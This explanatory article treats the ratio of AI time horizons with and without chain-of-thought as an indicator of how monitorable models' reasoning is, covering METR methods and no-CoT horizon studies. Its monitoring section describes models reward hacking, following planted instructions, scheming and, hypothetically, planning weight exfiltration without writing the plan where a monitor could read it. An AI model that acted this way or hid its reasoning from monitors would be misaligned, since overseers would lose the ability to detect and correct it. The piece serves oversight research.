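# The ratio between time horizons with and without chain-of-thought as a safety indicator

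## What is being compared, and why does it matter for safety?

A large language model can usually solve longer tasks when it writes out its reasoning, known as a chain of thought, than when it has to answer at once. Researchers can measure both abilities as time horizons. A time horizon is how long a person would need for tasks that the model gets right about half the time. The ratio is the time horizon with chain of thought divided by the time horizon without it. It interests AI safety researchers because it may indicate how much of a model's difficult reasoning still passes through text that others can read.

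A language model can answer a problem with or without first writing out its reasoning. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) compares several versions of one small model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, each trained to answer in a different format. One problem in the paper asks how long John, who writes 20 pages a day, will take to write three books of 400 pages each. One version writes that 3 × 400 = 1200 and that 1200 / 20 = 60, then answers 60. Another writes only the answer, 60. This comparison uses separately trained versions, but a tester can get much the same contrast from a single modern system by allowing or forbidding it to write anything before the answer.

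Both outputs are correct, but written steps make it easier for a reader to find a mistake. If the model had answered 20 days, its steps would probably have shown that it forgot to multiply by the number of books, whereas a bare "20" would show only that something went wrong. The comparison also included versions that do their intermediate steps in internal numbers instead of words. Their output on John's problem looks exactly like the bare answer, so a reader can't tell from the visible text alone how much work came before it.

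### Tokens, forward passes and written reasoning

The written steps help the model as well as the reader because of how the model produces text. A language model works with tokens, chunks of text that are often a word or part of a word. According to Mint's *The search for consciousness inside LLMs*, the model converts the tokens of a question into numbers and passes them through many layers of artificial neurons, and the final layer produces one new token. Each run through the layers is called a forward pass. The model adds the new token to the text and runs again, building a sentence token by token.

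The number of layers is normally fixed. Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* says frontier models, the most capable of their time, probably have around 100. In the transformer, the standard design, results move only from earlier layers to later ones. A result that emerges near the last layer cannot go back to the first for further work unless the model writes it down as a token, which the next forward pass reads. For this reason, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) describe the written text as a form of working memory in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*.

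When the model solves John's problem step by step, it first writes 1200 as text, and later passes read that number and divide it by 20. When it gives only the answer, it has to do both the multiplication and the division within the layers that lead up to the "60". Two short calculations fit in those layers, but a long chain of steps, each of which needs the result of the one before, may not.

A model's chain of thought, or CoT, is the text it writes to reason step by step before it answers. Researchers first elicited it through prompting, and in 2021 and 2022 several groups reported that models did better when users asked them to think out loud. Developers later trained models to do this. In *What Is a Reasoning Model?*, an IBM explainer, Bergmann defines a reasoning model as a language model with extra training to break complex problems into smaller steps before it gives a final output.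 He traces the concept to OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024.

This training matters for safety because developers usually reward the model for a correct final answer and leave the reasoning text alone, as Korbak and colleagues describe, so training shapes that text only through its contribution to the answer. Developers train final outputs to look helpful and harmless, which makes them a poor place to search for bad intentions. The chain of thought is under less direct pressure to look that way, and it may contain things the model has learned to keep out of its outputs. Bergmann notes that some products show this text to users, while others summarise or hide it.

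An answer-only response has no reasoning text before the answer. It can still take more than one forward pass, since the model needs one for every token, but none of the tokens may serve to work something out. This is easy to judge when the answer is one letter of a multiple-choice question, and harder when the answer is itself a long piece of writing.

### The 50% time horizon

Comparing the two ways of answering requires a measure of task difficulty. In 2025, METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), an organisation that tests the abilities of AI systems, proposed rating each task by how long a skilled person takes to do it (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*). A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time.

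The METR team assembled 170 tasks, most of them in software. One of the easiest, picking out the shell script from a list of four file names, takes a person about three seconds. Finding and fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, writing a program that converts data between formats with only examples to show the rules takes 56 minutes, and making a financial testing tool thirty times faster takes eight hours. The team ran each model about eight times on each task and fitted a curve relating its chance of success to the time a person needs. The chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and the model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

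The curve for o3, a 2025 OpenAI reasoning model, crosses 50% at about 110 minutes, so o3 has an estimated even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person that long. Newer models have much longer time horizons. In May 2026, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current set of tasks.

Tasks that take a person the same time can differ greatly in difficulty for a model, so an average success rate of 50% can hide a lot of variation. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page of running results, reports a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeds every time on roughly a third, fails every time on another third, and gets mixed results on the rest. A model's horizon is therefore of little use for predicting whether it will succeed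 on a particular task of about that length.

The working times come from people METR hired, who are professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity with about five years of relevant experience on average. For most tasks, METR takes the geometric mean of the times for their successful attempts. These people know their field but not the particular project, so METR compares them to a new hire or a freelance contractor. A task's measured length can depend heavily on who is timed. When Kwa and colleagues tried their method on a small set of METR's own code repairs, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code.

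The time horizon measures a task's length by how long people take to do it, not by how long an AI system runs. METR reports that AI agents, systems that carry out a task through a series of actions, are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR also counts a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task. A typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts. Such work involves many steps that depend on one another, and a written record helps a model most with steps of this kind.

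METR lets its agents write as they work, use tools and recover from mistakes, so its published figures for reasoning models are with-CoT horizons. The answer-only horizon, which many researchers call the no-CoT horizon, is defined the same way, but for a model that must answer without writing any reasoning. The ratio is the with-CoT horizon divided by the answer-only horizon.

### Monitoring and scheming

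Safety researchers care about the difference because they can inspect a chain of thought. CoT monitoring means checking a model's written reasoning for signs of harmful intent or plans. Korbak and colleagues describe the monitor as an automated system that reads the reasoning, along with other relevant information, and flags whatever looks suspicious. The developer can then block the response, substitute a safer action or investigate further. Astral Codex Ten observes that thousands of AI systems may write millions of pages, which is more than people can read as it appears, so the monitoring is left to other AI systems, which also make mistakes.

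Reading models' reasoning has already exposed misbehaviour. Models that exploited flaws in their training tasks, or followed malicious instructions planted on a website, have often written in their reasoning that they were doing so, sometimes in phrases as blunt as "Let's hack". In some of the studies Korbak and colleagues review, monitors that could read the reasoning caught misbehaviour more effectively than monitors that saw only the model's actions. The reasoning can also expose a faulty test, for instance by showing that a model recognises it is being evaluated and may be behaving differently as a result.

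Scheming, in which a model pursues hidden goals while appearing to comply with what people want, is the hardest behaviour to catch without reading the model's chain of thought. A model that schemed well would pass ordinary tests of behaviour, because passing them would serve its hidden goals. Korbak and colleagues report that when models have pretended to have acceptable goals in pursuit of others, the chain of thought has so far often revealed the pretence. They see this as a way to learn about a model's motives before it has done any harm.

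Suppose an AI agent tried to copy its own weights, the numbers that make up the model, to a computer outside its developer's control. It would have to work out where the files are, which transfers would attract attention, how to disguise them and when to act, and each of these decisions depends on the others. If the model needs to write down its reasoning to plan all this, a monitor that reads the text has a chance to raise the alarm before any files move. A model that can do the planning within its forward passes could leave the plan out of its text, and the monitor would then see only a series of actions, each of which may look innocent. Even when a model needs to write out its hard reasoning, monitoring can fail, because the text may be incomplete or misleading and some harmful acts take too little thought to need writing down.

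### How the question arose

The paper by Korbak and colleagues (July 2025) has about forty authors from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations. They called the readability of models' reasoning a fragile opportunity. The measurements they asked for included tests of how well a model can reason without writing anything down, for example in a single forward pass.

In December 2025, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, published an estimate of about 3.5 minutes for the answer-only 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on mathematics problems. This figure is less reliable than METR's figure for o3 because a language model estimated the human times behind it. If those times were all twice too long, the horizon would be too. The figure also covers only mathematics, and a model's ability to answer at once could easily differ in other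 subjects.

In June 2026, Ward, Gould, Woodruff and co-authors including Greenblatt extended this work to other kinds of task in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. They estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 has a time horizon of about three minutes without chain-of-thought. In the online discussion of the study, a reader suggested publishing the ratio of the two horizons as an index.

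Other researchers have studied the design of the models. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, defined a measure of the longest computation a model can carry out without readable intermediate steps, and calculated upper limits on it for Google's Gemma 3 models. This measure describes how much unwritten reasoning a model's design allows, while an answer-only horizon measures what a trained model can do within that limit. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) proposed a more specific version of the measure in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*. They regard it as a complement to tests of answer-only ability, not a substitute for them.

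Sheffield and colleagues note that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026, is substantially harder to monitor than that of the company's earlier models. They consider the cause unclear, though the public evidence is compatible with a design change that allows more computation between one written token and the next. OpenAI's researchers have since studied the company's models from GPT-5 to Astra. According to the Russian business magazine Инк, they found that newer models can increasingly solve hard tasks without writing out the intermediate steps in detail, and they linked the loss of transparency to growing ability, design choices, training methods and the wish to save computation. They also cautioned that a model's ability to alter its written reasoning does not prove an intent to deceive.

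The ratio of the two horizons would measure one part of this change. We need to know how large the ratio is for current models, whether it is rising or falling, and what a fall would mean for people who rely on reading what a model writes.

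## How is the ratio calculated, and what does its size mean?

To calculate the ratio, a tester gives a model the same set of tasks twice, once allowing written reasoning and once forbidding it. The tester then fits a curve to each round's results to estimate its time horizon, and divides the horizon with chain-of-thought by the horizon without it.

### Fitting the curves

Kwa and colleagues use a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that statisticians often use for results that can only be pass or fail. If a task takes a person T minutes, the model's chance of success is

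P(success) = logistic(a − b × log₂ T), where logistic(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The term log₂ T is the number of doublings from one minute to T, so it is 3 for an eight-minute task and about 9 for an eight-hour task. The logistic function turns the number in the bracket into a probability, which is 0.5 when that number is zero, approaches 1 as it increases, and approaches 0 as it decreases.

Each curve has its own a and b. The slope b determines how fast success falls as tasks get longer. The bracket is zero when log₂ T equals a/b, so

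50% horizon = 2^(a/b)

In an analysis of how its modelling choices affect its results, METR (2026) writes the same curve with natural logarithms and puts the horizon directly into the formula. The slope in this version, β, is b divided by 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2. Fitting the curve means finding the values that make the observed passes and failures most probable. METR weights each task by one over the square root of the number of tasks in its family, so 16 versions of a crossword puzzle count as much as four unrelated tasks. Ward and colleagues used the same kind of fit for their answer-only horizons.

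In an invented example, a model that may write out its reasoning has a curve with a = 5.344 and b = 0.6, which gives a horizon of 480 minutes, or eight hours. When the same model must answer at once, its curve has a = 1.426 and b = 0.9, which gives a horizon of 3 minutes. The ratio, R, is 480 / 3 = 160. On a task that takes a person an hour, this model succeeds about 86% of the time with written reasoning and about 2% without it.

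### Reading the size of the ratio

A ratio of 160 is easier to interpret as a number of doublings. Written reasoning increases the length of task that the model can do with a 50% success rate from 3 minutes to 480, which is about 7.3 doublings (log₂ 160). A ratio of 1 would mean that written reasoning makes no difference, and a lower ratio would mean that it makes the model worse.

Neither horizon counts the model's own steps, so R = 160 does not mean that the model does 160 times as much reasoning in text as in its forward passes. It also does not mean that a monitor would see 159 out of 160 harmful plans. In a note on the limits of its method, METR (2026) similarly warns that doubling a single horizon does not double the share of work that people can hand over to the model.

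The ratio also doesn't show how long either horizon is. A model whose horizon is 48 minutes with chain-of-thought and 18 seconds without it also has a ratio of 160, but it can do far less without chain-of-thought than a model that can manage three-minute tasks without it. Anyone who publishes the ratio should therefore publish both horizons.

### The ratio at other levels of reliability

Testers could just as well ask how long a task can be before success drops below 80%. The logistic function reaches 0.8 when its bracket equals ln 4, or about 1.386, so

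80% horizon = 50% horizon × 2^(−1.386/b)

A small b makes the curve shallow, which puts the 80% horizon far below the 50% horizon. The invented model has a shallower curve with CoT than without it, so its horizon with CoT shrinks more when the required reliability rises.

| Success rate | With-CoT horizon | Answer-only horizon | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | about 2,380 minutes | about 8.7 minutes | about 273 |
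| 50% | 480 minutes | 3 minutes | 160 |
| 80% | about 97 minutes | about 1.03 minutes | about 94 |

All three ratios describe the same model and the same two curves. For any success rate p, with bc for the with-CoT slope and b0 for the answer-only slope, the general rule is

R at p = R at 50% × 2^(−ln(p/(1 − p)) × (1/bc − 1/b0))

If the slopes are equal, the last bracket is zero and the ratio is the same at every success rate. Otherwise the ratio varies with the success rate, so it means little unless that rate is also given.

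The slope of 0.6 is realistic for with-CoT tests. It makes the 50% horizon about five times as long as the 80% horizon, and Kwa and colleagues found that it was four to six times as long in the models they tested. There is some reason to think that these models share a slope. Of the versions of its fit that METR tested, the one with a single slope for all models best predicted results on tasks left out of the fit. But METR's agents could all write out their reasoning, so we can't tell from this result whether answer-only curves have the same slope.

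An 80% ratio is also a poor check on a 50% ratio, because both come from the same two-parameter curves. METR explains in its note on limitations that if a model gets better at very hard tasks, the curve can become shallower and the model's 80% horizon can fall. METR also finds that reasonable alternative curves can as much as double the 80% horizons of recent models, while *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, an independent reanalysis, argues that METR's 80% figures are off by an order of magnitude. Ratios at 99% can't be measured yet, since METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of task lengths.

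The choice of success rate can affect how fast the ratio grows as well as how large it is. In the discussion of *METR Time Horizons*, an online post about METR's early 2026 figures, readers noticed that the 50% and 80% horizons had long grown at the same rate, but the 80% horizon had recently grown more slowly. If answer-only curves kept their slope through such a period, the ratio would rise faster at 50% than at 80%.

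### How fast the ratio grows

Suppose the with-CoT horizon doubles every Dc days and the answer-only horizon doubles every D0 days. After t days, the with-CoT horizon has gone through t/Dc doublings and the answer-only horizon through t/D0. Dividing one horizon by the other subtracts their doublings, so the ratio has gone through t/Dc − t/D0. It therefore doubles every

1 / (1/Dc − 1/D0) days

If the invented model's successors double their with-CoT horizon every 180 days and their answer-only horizon every 360 days, the ratio R doubles every 360 days. After 360 days, the horizons are 1,920 minutes and 6 minutes, and R is 320. Ward and colleagues compare doubling times of 182 days with CoT and 373 days without, at which R would double about every 355 days.

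The ratio falls when D0 is shorter than Dc. If the answer-only horizon doubles every 120 days and the with-CoT horizon still doubles every 180, the formula gives −360, so the ratio halves every 360 days. After 360 days, the with-CoT horizon is 1,920 minutes, the answer-only horizon is 24 minutes, and R is 80. The ratio has halved even though the model has improved both with and without CoT. In the earlier case, the ratio rose even though the answer-only horizon also grew, from three minutes to six.

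Some people prefer to state growth per year rather than as a doubling time. *METR Time Horizons* converts a doubling every seven months into growth of about 3.3 times a year, and one every three and a half months into about ten times. To get the ratio's yearly growth, divide the with-CoT horizon's yearly growth factor by the answer-only horizon's. If the first grows fourfold in a year and the second twofold, the ratio doubles.

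When the two doubling times are close, a small error in either one can make a falling ratio look like a rising one, or the reverse. If Dc is 180 days, the ratio doubles about every five years when D0 is 200 days, but halves in a little over five years when D0 is 165 days.

### Turning the ratio into a lag

The gap can also be expressed as a lag, which is how long ago the best performance with CoT was at the level of today's best answer-only performance. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assesses the risks from AI agents used inside AI companies, gives this lag for mathematics benchmarks.

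If the with-CoT horizon has doubled steadily every Dc days, then L days ago it was smaller by a factor of 2^(L/Dc). By the definition of the lag, its value L days ago equals today's answer-only horizon. Today's with-CoT horizon is therefore 2^(L/Dc) times today's answer-only horizon, which gives

R = 2^(L/Dc), or equivalently L = Dc × log₂ R

With a doubling time of 180 days, a lag of 720 days equals four doublings, which gives a ratio of 16. The invented model's ratio of 160 corresponds to a lag of about 1,320 days, or 3.6 years.

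If Dc stays constant, a constant lag means a constant ratio, and answer-only performance follows the same path as with-CoT performance some years later. If the answer-only horizon doubles half as fast as the with-CoT horizon, the lag grows by six months every year.

The same lag can correspond to a different ratio when the growth rate changes. Suppose the with-CoT horizon begins to double every 90 days instead of every 180, while the lag stays at 720 days. After 720 days of faster growth, the lag covers eight doublings instead of four, and the ratio has risen from 16 to 256. Reporting only the lag would miss this increase. When growth is uneven, it is safer to find the date when the measured with-CoT horizon equaled the current no-CoT horizon and count the doublings since then than to use the formula.

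### Making a like-for-like comparison

A valid ratio needs two tests of the same model that differ only in whether the model may write before it answers. Differences in tool access are easy to overlook. METR's agents can run code and look things up, and if the answer-only test removes these tools along with the written reasoning, the ratio includes the effect of the tools as well as the effect of the reasoning.

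The software around the model should also stay the same. METR (2026) compared two testing platforms on its earlier set of tasks and measured a horizon for OpenAI's GPT-4o of 9.2 minutes on one and 6.0 minutes on the other. The uncertainty ranges overlapped widely, but in a task-by-task comparison, GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly better on the older platform.

The ratio also depends on whether the tester adds filler text before the model's immediate answer. *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* describes an experiment that put irrelevant text, such as a string of numbers, between a maths problem and the model's answer. Claude Opus 4.5's score rose from 45% to 51%. If the problems were all about equally long and the slope were 0.9, as in the invented example, this gain would make the answer-only horizon about a fifth longer and reduce a ratio of 160 to about 133. A tester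 who adds filler one year and leaves it out the next would see the ratio change even if the models stayed the same.

Both horizons must also come from the same tasks. METR reports in a note on limitations that horizons for using a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and research tasks, partly because models perceive images poorly. Dividing a software horizon by an answer-only horizon from another subject could therefore give a large ratio even if written reasoning made no difference. Horizons differ even between sets of software tasks. Kwa and colleagues found that Claude 3 Opus had a horizon of 6.4 minutes on their own tasks and 0.8 minutes on SWE-bench Verified, a set of repairs to open-source code. OpenAI's o1 had a shorter horizon on their tasks (39 minutes) than on SWE-bench Verified (51 minutes).

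The ratio depends on the set of tasks, even when both horizons are measured on the same set. When METR enlarged its collection from 170 to 228 tasks, GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, while that of a late-2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. GPT-5's horizon went from 16 times GPT-4's to 59 times, though neither model had changed. METR attributes such shifts mainly to the tasks and to chance. The ratio of one model's two horizons could shift just as much, because it also compares performance on short tasks and long ones. Anyone tracking the ratio over time should therefore keep the tasks fixed, or measure the older models again whenever the tasks change.

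Scoring needs the same care, since the method can change the measured horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about an hour under METR's pass-or-fail scoring, but nearly two hours when Kwa and colleagues gave partial credit. Lucky guesses can inflate the answer-only horizon in particular, because short questions are often multiple choice. If a model guesses correctly a quarter of the time when it doesn't know the answer, it scores 50% at the length where it knows only a third of the answers. In the invented example, uncorrected guessing would raise the answer-only horizon from 3 minutes to about 5.

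Finally, each curve should cross 50% within the range of task lengths that the tester has run. The with-CoT curves of the strongest models now cross near the upper end of METR's collection, which has no tasks longer than 30 hours, and the estimated horizon there starts to depend heavily on the assumed shape of the curve. METR demonstrated this with Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon was about 12 hours. When METR changed the data so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes, its horizon fell to 9 hours, even though the change only improved its results. The fitted curve no longer had to account for failures on easy tasks, so it became steeper and crossed 50% at a shorter task length.

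Similar problems occur in the middle of the range. According to *How to game the METR plot*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on nearly 60% of tasks between one and two hours long, but its fitted horizon was 59 minutes because it failed every task between two and four hours. A small number of tasks can also change a horizon substantially. Removing the public tasks, about 15% of METR's collection, lowers Opus 4.6's horizon from almost 12 hours to just over 7.

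Fitting the answer-only curve, by contrast, requires many short tasks. Most of Kwa and colleagues' very short tasks take between 2 and 15 seconds, and their longer ones mostly take more than 4 minutes. They acknowledge that this gap limits their ability to measure horizons in between, which would include a three-minute answer-only horizon. To measure both horizons well, a single collection of tasks would need good coverage from a few seconds to well beyond eight hours.

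Even a small error in fitting the curves can widen the gap between the two horizons. Until March 2026, METR's software included a penalty that made every curve slightly too shallow, which tended to shorten the horizons of weak models and lengthen those of strong ones. The same penalty would probably have made the ratio too large, because on the same tasks a model performs like a weak one when it must answer at once and like a strong one when it can reason in text.

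### When errors in human times cancel

An error that multiplies all human times by the same factor doesn't change the ratio. If the people timed on the tasks worked at half the normal speed, the invented model's horizons would double to 960 minutes and 6 minutes, and the ratio would still be 160. METR reports that using the arithmetic mean instead of the geometric mean to average its human times would make them about 25% longer. This wouldn't change the ratio either, provided the times for short and long tasks grew by the same percentage.

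Errors that vary with task length do not cancel in the ratio. The people who estimated times for the SWE-bench Verified tasks assumed an engineer had already spent a few hours getting to know the code. Kwa and colleagues assigned a typical time of 3.9 minutes to fixes estimated at under 15 minutes, but the people they hired to do four of these fixes took 32.9 minutes on average. For fixes estimated at one to four hours, the typical time of 120 minutes was close to the measured 131.6. If a model's horizons with and without chain-of-thought fell at these two points, the ratio would be 31 using the estimates and 4 using the measured times. The comparison uses only six tasks, so it's best taken as a warning about how large the error can be.

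Overestimating how long the work in short tasks takes can also make the ratio too small. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 human attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. If two of the three minutes in the invented answer-only horizon were spent this way, the horizon for the work itself would be one minute. Subtracting two minutes from the with-CoT horizon would hardly change it, so the ratio would rise from 160 to 478.

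METR has measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and relies on estimates for the rest. The measured times leave out failed attempts, which are often more than half of all attempts on long tasks. Kwa and colleagues expect this omission to make long tasks look shorter than they are, which would make the ratio too small.

Random errors in the task times, by contrast, make the ratio too large. METR calculates that 80% of individual human times fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. The tasks listed as longest therefore probably include many whose times are too high, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models but has little effect on weaker ones. METR's rough correction would cut the 50% horizons of leading models by about 30%, though METR can't rule out anything from no cut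 to a 60% cut. In the invented example, a 30% cut would lower the with-CoT horizon to 336 minutes and the ratio to 112.

The choice of tasks adds further uncertainty. Kwa and colleagues found that errors in different models' horizons tend to be correlated, because an unusually hard set of tasks lowers them all. This makes comparisons between models somewhat more precise than the individual horizons. The ratio probably benefits less, because its two horizons depend largely on different tasks. In the invented example, one depends on tasks of a few minutes and the other on tasks of several hours. METR's horizons have typically been uncertain by a factor of about two in each direction. If both horizons had unrelated errors of that size, the ratio would be uncertain by a factor of about 2.7, and an estimate of 160 would be compatible with true values from about 60 to 430.

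## How long are the tasks that models solve without written reasoning?

The June 2026 study by Ward and colleagues estimated GPT-5.5's answer-only horizon at about three minutes. By September, a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, had overtaken GPT-5.5. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, the team's follow-up with most of the same questions, puts Astra's horizon between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. Both estimates are rough, largely because the researchers had few long tasks to test.

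### The questions and the ban on reasoning

The researchers tested 14 models on 43 benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. The models range from GPT-2 (released in 2019) to GPT-5.5, and the benchmarks cover subjects including maths, coding, general knowledge and the use of software tools. Some benchmarks test skills that could help a model evade control, such as reasoning about how to scheme, or steganography, which means hiding a message in innocent-looking text.

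The 37 benchmarks that the team reused for Astra contain about 29,000 questions, with 25 in the smallest and 5,250 in the largest. The researchers weight every benchmark equally so that the large ones don't dominate the results, and they correct the scores for lucky guesses.

The researchers wrote instructions for each benchmark and restricted the output format to stop the models from reasoning in text. A model can't write out a calculation if it may write only a single letter or number. They also ran GPT-5.5 with its reasoning setting at "none" so that it wouldn't produce a chain of thought before the answer.

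The main results come from 32 benchmarks with short answers, which a model can give in one or a few forward passes. The other 11 require longer writing or a series of actions, and the researchers analyse them separately.

### Human minutes and reasoning tokens

To estimate a horizon, the researchers needed to know how long each question takes a person. They defined this as the average time someone needs with a calculator, paper and pencil, but no language model. They already had measured times for some benchmarks, and they timed people in small trials for others. For the rest, they showed Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model, example human times and asked it to estimate the times.

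The researchers also measured difficulty without using human times. They had o3-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model, attempt each question eight times with written reasoning. They took the lowest number of reasoning tokens in any successful attempt as the question's length, because longer attempts used more reasoning than the question requires. For example, if o3-mini solves a question on three of its eight attempts, using 900, 1,400 and 2,600 tokens, the question counts as 900 tokens long. A model's reasoning-token horizon is the length, in o3-mini's tokens, of questions that the model gets right half the time without writing any reasoning.

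This measure depends on a single model, o3-mini. If o3-mini uses more tokens than it needs on puzzles, puzzles will look longer than they should. The researchers also drop every question that o3-mini never solves, because those questions have no token count. They report that models rarely solve these questions when answering immediately, so most would have counted as failures. Leaving them out may make the reasoning-token horizon a little too long.

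The researchers used bootstrapping to estimate how much the results depend on chance. They repeated the calculation 10,000 times, each time drawing a new set of benchmarks at random from the original set, so that some appeared more than once and others not at all. They resampled the questions in each benchmark and the model's repeated attempts at each question in the same way, and randomly varied the human times to allow for errors in them. The 95% interval is the middle 95% of the 10,000 results. The researchers didn't vary the token counts, so their intervals for the reasoning-token horizon omit that source of error and are probably too narrow.

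### Three minutes, doubling about once a year

The 95% interval for GPT-5.5's three-minute horizon runs from 50 seconds to 62 minutes. The researchers are more certain about how fast models' horizons have grown since 2019.

| Measure | GPT-5.5 | Doubling time (95% interval) | Projection for 2028 | Projection for 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human time | about 3 minutes | 373 days (167–691) | about 7 minutes | about 25 minutes |
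| o3-mini reasoning tokens | about 1,500 | 437 days (341–571) | about 3,700 | about 12,000 |

The horizon would grow by a factor of about 4.5 a year at the fast end of the interval for human time, and by a factor of about 1.44 at the slow end. The doubling time is less sensitive than the horizon to errors in the human times, because an error that scales all the times by the same factor leaves it unchanged.

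The trend also stays roughly the same if the researchers add the benchmarks with longer answers or leave out any one model. When they fit a separate trend to each subject, the doubling times range from 246 to 387 days, so the growth doesn't come from one subject alone.

The projections assume that the trend continues. Ward and colleagues calculate that even at the slow end of their interval, the horizon would be almost ten minutes by 2030. At the fast end, a horizon of three minutes in April 2026 would double every 167 days and reach about 13 hours by the start of 2030. The central figure of 25 minutes is a weak basis for planning because the range is so wide.

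### The shortage of long tasks

A reader pointed out in the online discussion of the study that only one benchmark in the main set has tasks that take a person more than half an hour. In this benchmark, which comes from SHADE-Arena, the model reads a record of an AI agent's work and judges whether the agent committed sabotage. The score is the share of sabotage the model catches when its threshold is set to flag about 1.5% of innocent records. GPT-5.5 catches 56% if it sees only the agent's actions, and 99% if it also sees the agent's reasoning.

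Another reader noticed that, in the results, Claude Opus 4.7 does well on tasks that take a person less than a minute, badly on tasks of about five minutes, and well again on tasks of about an hour. A logistic curve can't fit this pattern because it only falls as tasks get longer.

This is probably because the hour-long tasks are all of one kind, which models are good at. A person may need most of the hour to read the record, whereas a model can process all of its text in parallel. If so, the human time for these tasks reflects reading more than reasoning, and success on them is weak evidence that a model can do an hour's worth of human reasoning in its forward passes.

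The researchers replied that their full collection has many tasks over half an hour, and that including them changes the trend only slightly. By the first reader's count, the full collection has about seven benchmarks in this range instead of one. The researchers added that when they randomly vary the human completion times, some shorter questions move above half an hour. This is a reasonable way to allow for errors in the times, but it provides no new evidence about how models do on tasks that really take an hour.

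The shortage of long tasks matters more because the result depends unevenly on the benchmarks. In a logistic fit, the questions that a model gets right about half the time have the most effect on where the curve crosses 50%. GPT-4o's horizon is roughly 0.9 minutes and GPT-5.5's is 3 minutes, so the measured gain between them depends mostly on questions of about one to three minutes. The first reader's rough calculation suggested that one benchmark, on detecting sabotage in code, had more than twice as much influence on this gain as any other.

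The researchers agreed that this benchmark, SHADE-Arena and a few others have a strong effect. They then refitted the trend leaving out each benchmark in turn, and no omission changed their conclusions about the doubling time or its uncertainty. The reader accepted that the trend was fairly robust, but argued that related benchmarks should be removed together. SHADE-Arena is in the main set twice, once with the agent's reasoning and once without, so removing one version leaves the other.

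The 10,000 repetitions have the same weakness. With 32 benchmarks to draw from, any given benchmark is absent from about 36% of the repetitions, but both versions of SHADE-Arena are absent together from only about 13%. Resampling also can't correct for a poor choice of benchmarks. The reader gave a deliberately extreme example in which 10 of the 32 benchmarks test knowledge of baseball players' birthdays. A model that memorised the birthdays would appear to make a large gain with a narrow interval, even if its reasoning had not improved.

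Another concern is that many of the most influential benchmarks rely on Claude's estimates of how long the questions take humans. When the researchers use only questions with measured human times, the doubling time is 349 days, close to the main estimate, so it seems unlikely that Claude's estimates created the trend. But the 95% interval runs from 166 to 1,883 days, and at the upper end the horizon would grow by only about 14% a year. We therefore can't tell from the measured times alone whether answer-only ability is growing quickly or slowly.

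### Why agentic tasks blur the measure

Tasks for AI agents could supply the missing long tasks, but a model can do much of its reasoning through its actions, even if it writes no explanation.

Suppose an AI agent repairs a program using tool calls, which are instructions that other software carries out. It runs a test, reads the error message, opens the file named in the message, changes a line and runs the test again. Each result becomes part of the input to later forward passes, so the agent never has to work out the whole repair in one pass. Even if the repair would take a person an hour, the agent may have needed only a few seconds' worth of human reasoning between tool calls.

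Code can also serve as a chain of thought. A model may write its plan in comments, which the computer ignores when it runs the program, or add code that the program never uses. One reader had the impression that this was especially common in models from around early 2025, after developers had trained them heavily on programming contests without requiring readable code.

The researchers tried to prevent written reasoning with strict instructions. On TerminalBench, a set of tasks that an agent completes by typing commands, they forbade comments and told the model not to plan inside printed messages or stored text. On SHADE-Arena's agentic tasks, they allowed only tool calls. These rules remove the obvious places to reason, but each line of a command or program the model writes can still help it write the next.

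Including the agentic tasks raises the estimated horizons of the newest models, which can complete some long software tasks using only tool calls, and slightly shortens the overall doubling time. Including tasks with longer written answers has a similar effect. When the team added six such benchmarks to its main estimate for Astra, the horizon rose by about a third.

A monitor can read tool calls and code, so a long horizon on agentic tasks doesn't mean that all of the model's reasoning was hidden. This is a good reason to keep such tasks out of the main figure, as Ward and colleagues do.

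### Recall, reasoning and the lower bound

Even a one-token answer may involve less reasoning than the time a human would need suggests. A person might spend several minutes working out the answer to a chemistry question that a model remembers from training. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that some of their benchmarks include factual recall questions. They think their main figure tracks reasoning well, though not perfectly, because many of the other questions require a lot of reasoning.

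GPT-5.5's scores vary greatly with the type of question. When it answers immediately, it gets 100% on arithmetic and 64% on GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions), but only 3% on KenKen, a number puzzle in which every entry limits what can go in the other squares. A reader of the study reported that GPT-5.5 can't reliably count down from a number while replacing every multiple of seven with a word, even with numbers below 100. Most people could decide within seconds whether to replace a given number. A three-minute horizon is therefore an average over very different abilities, and it doesn't mean that GPT-5.5 can, without written reasoning, do every task that takes a person three minutes.

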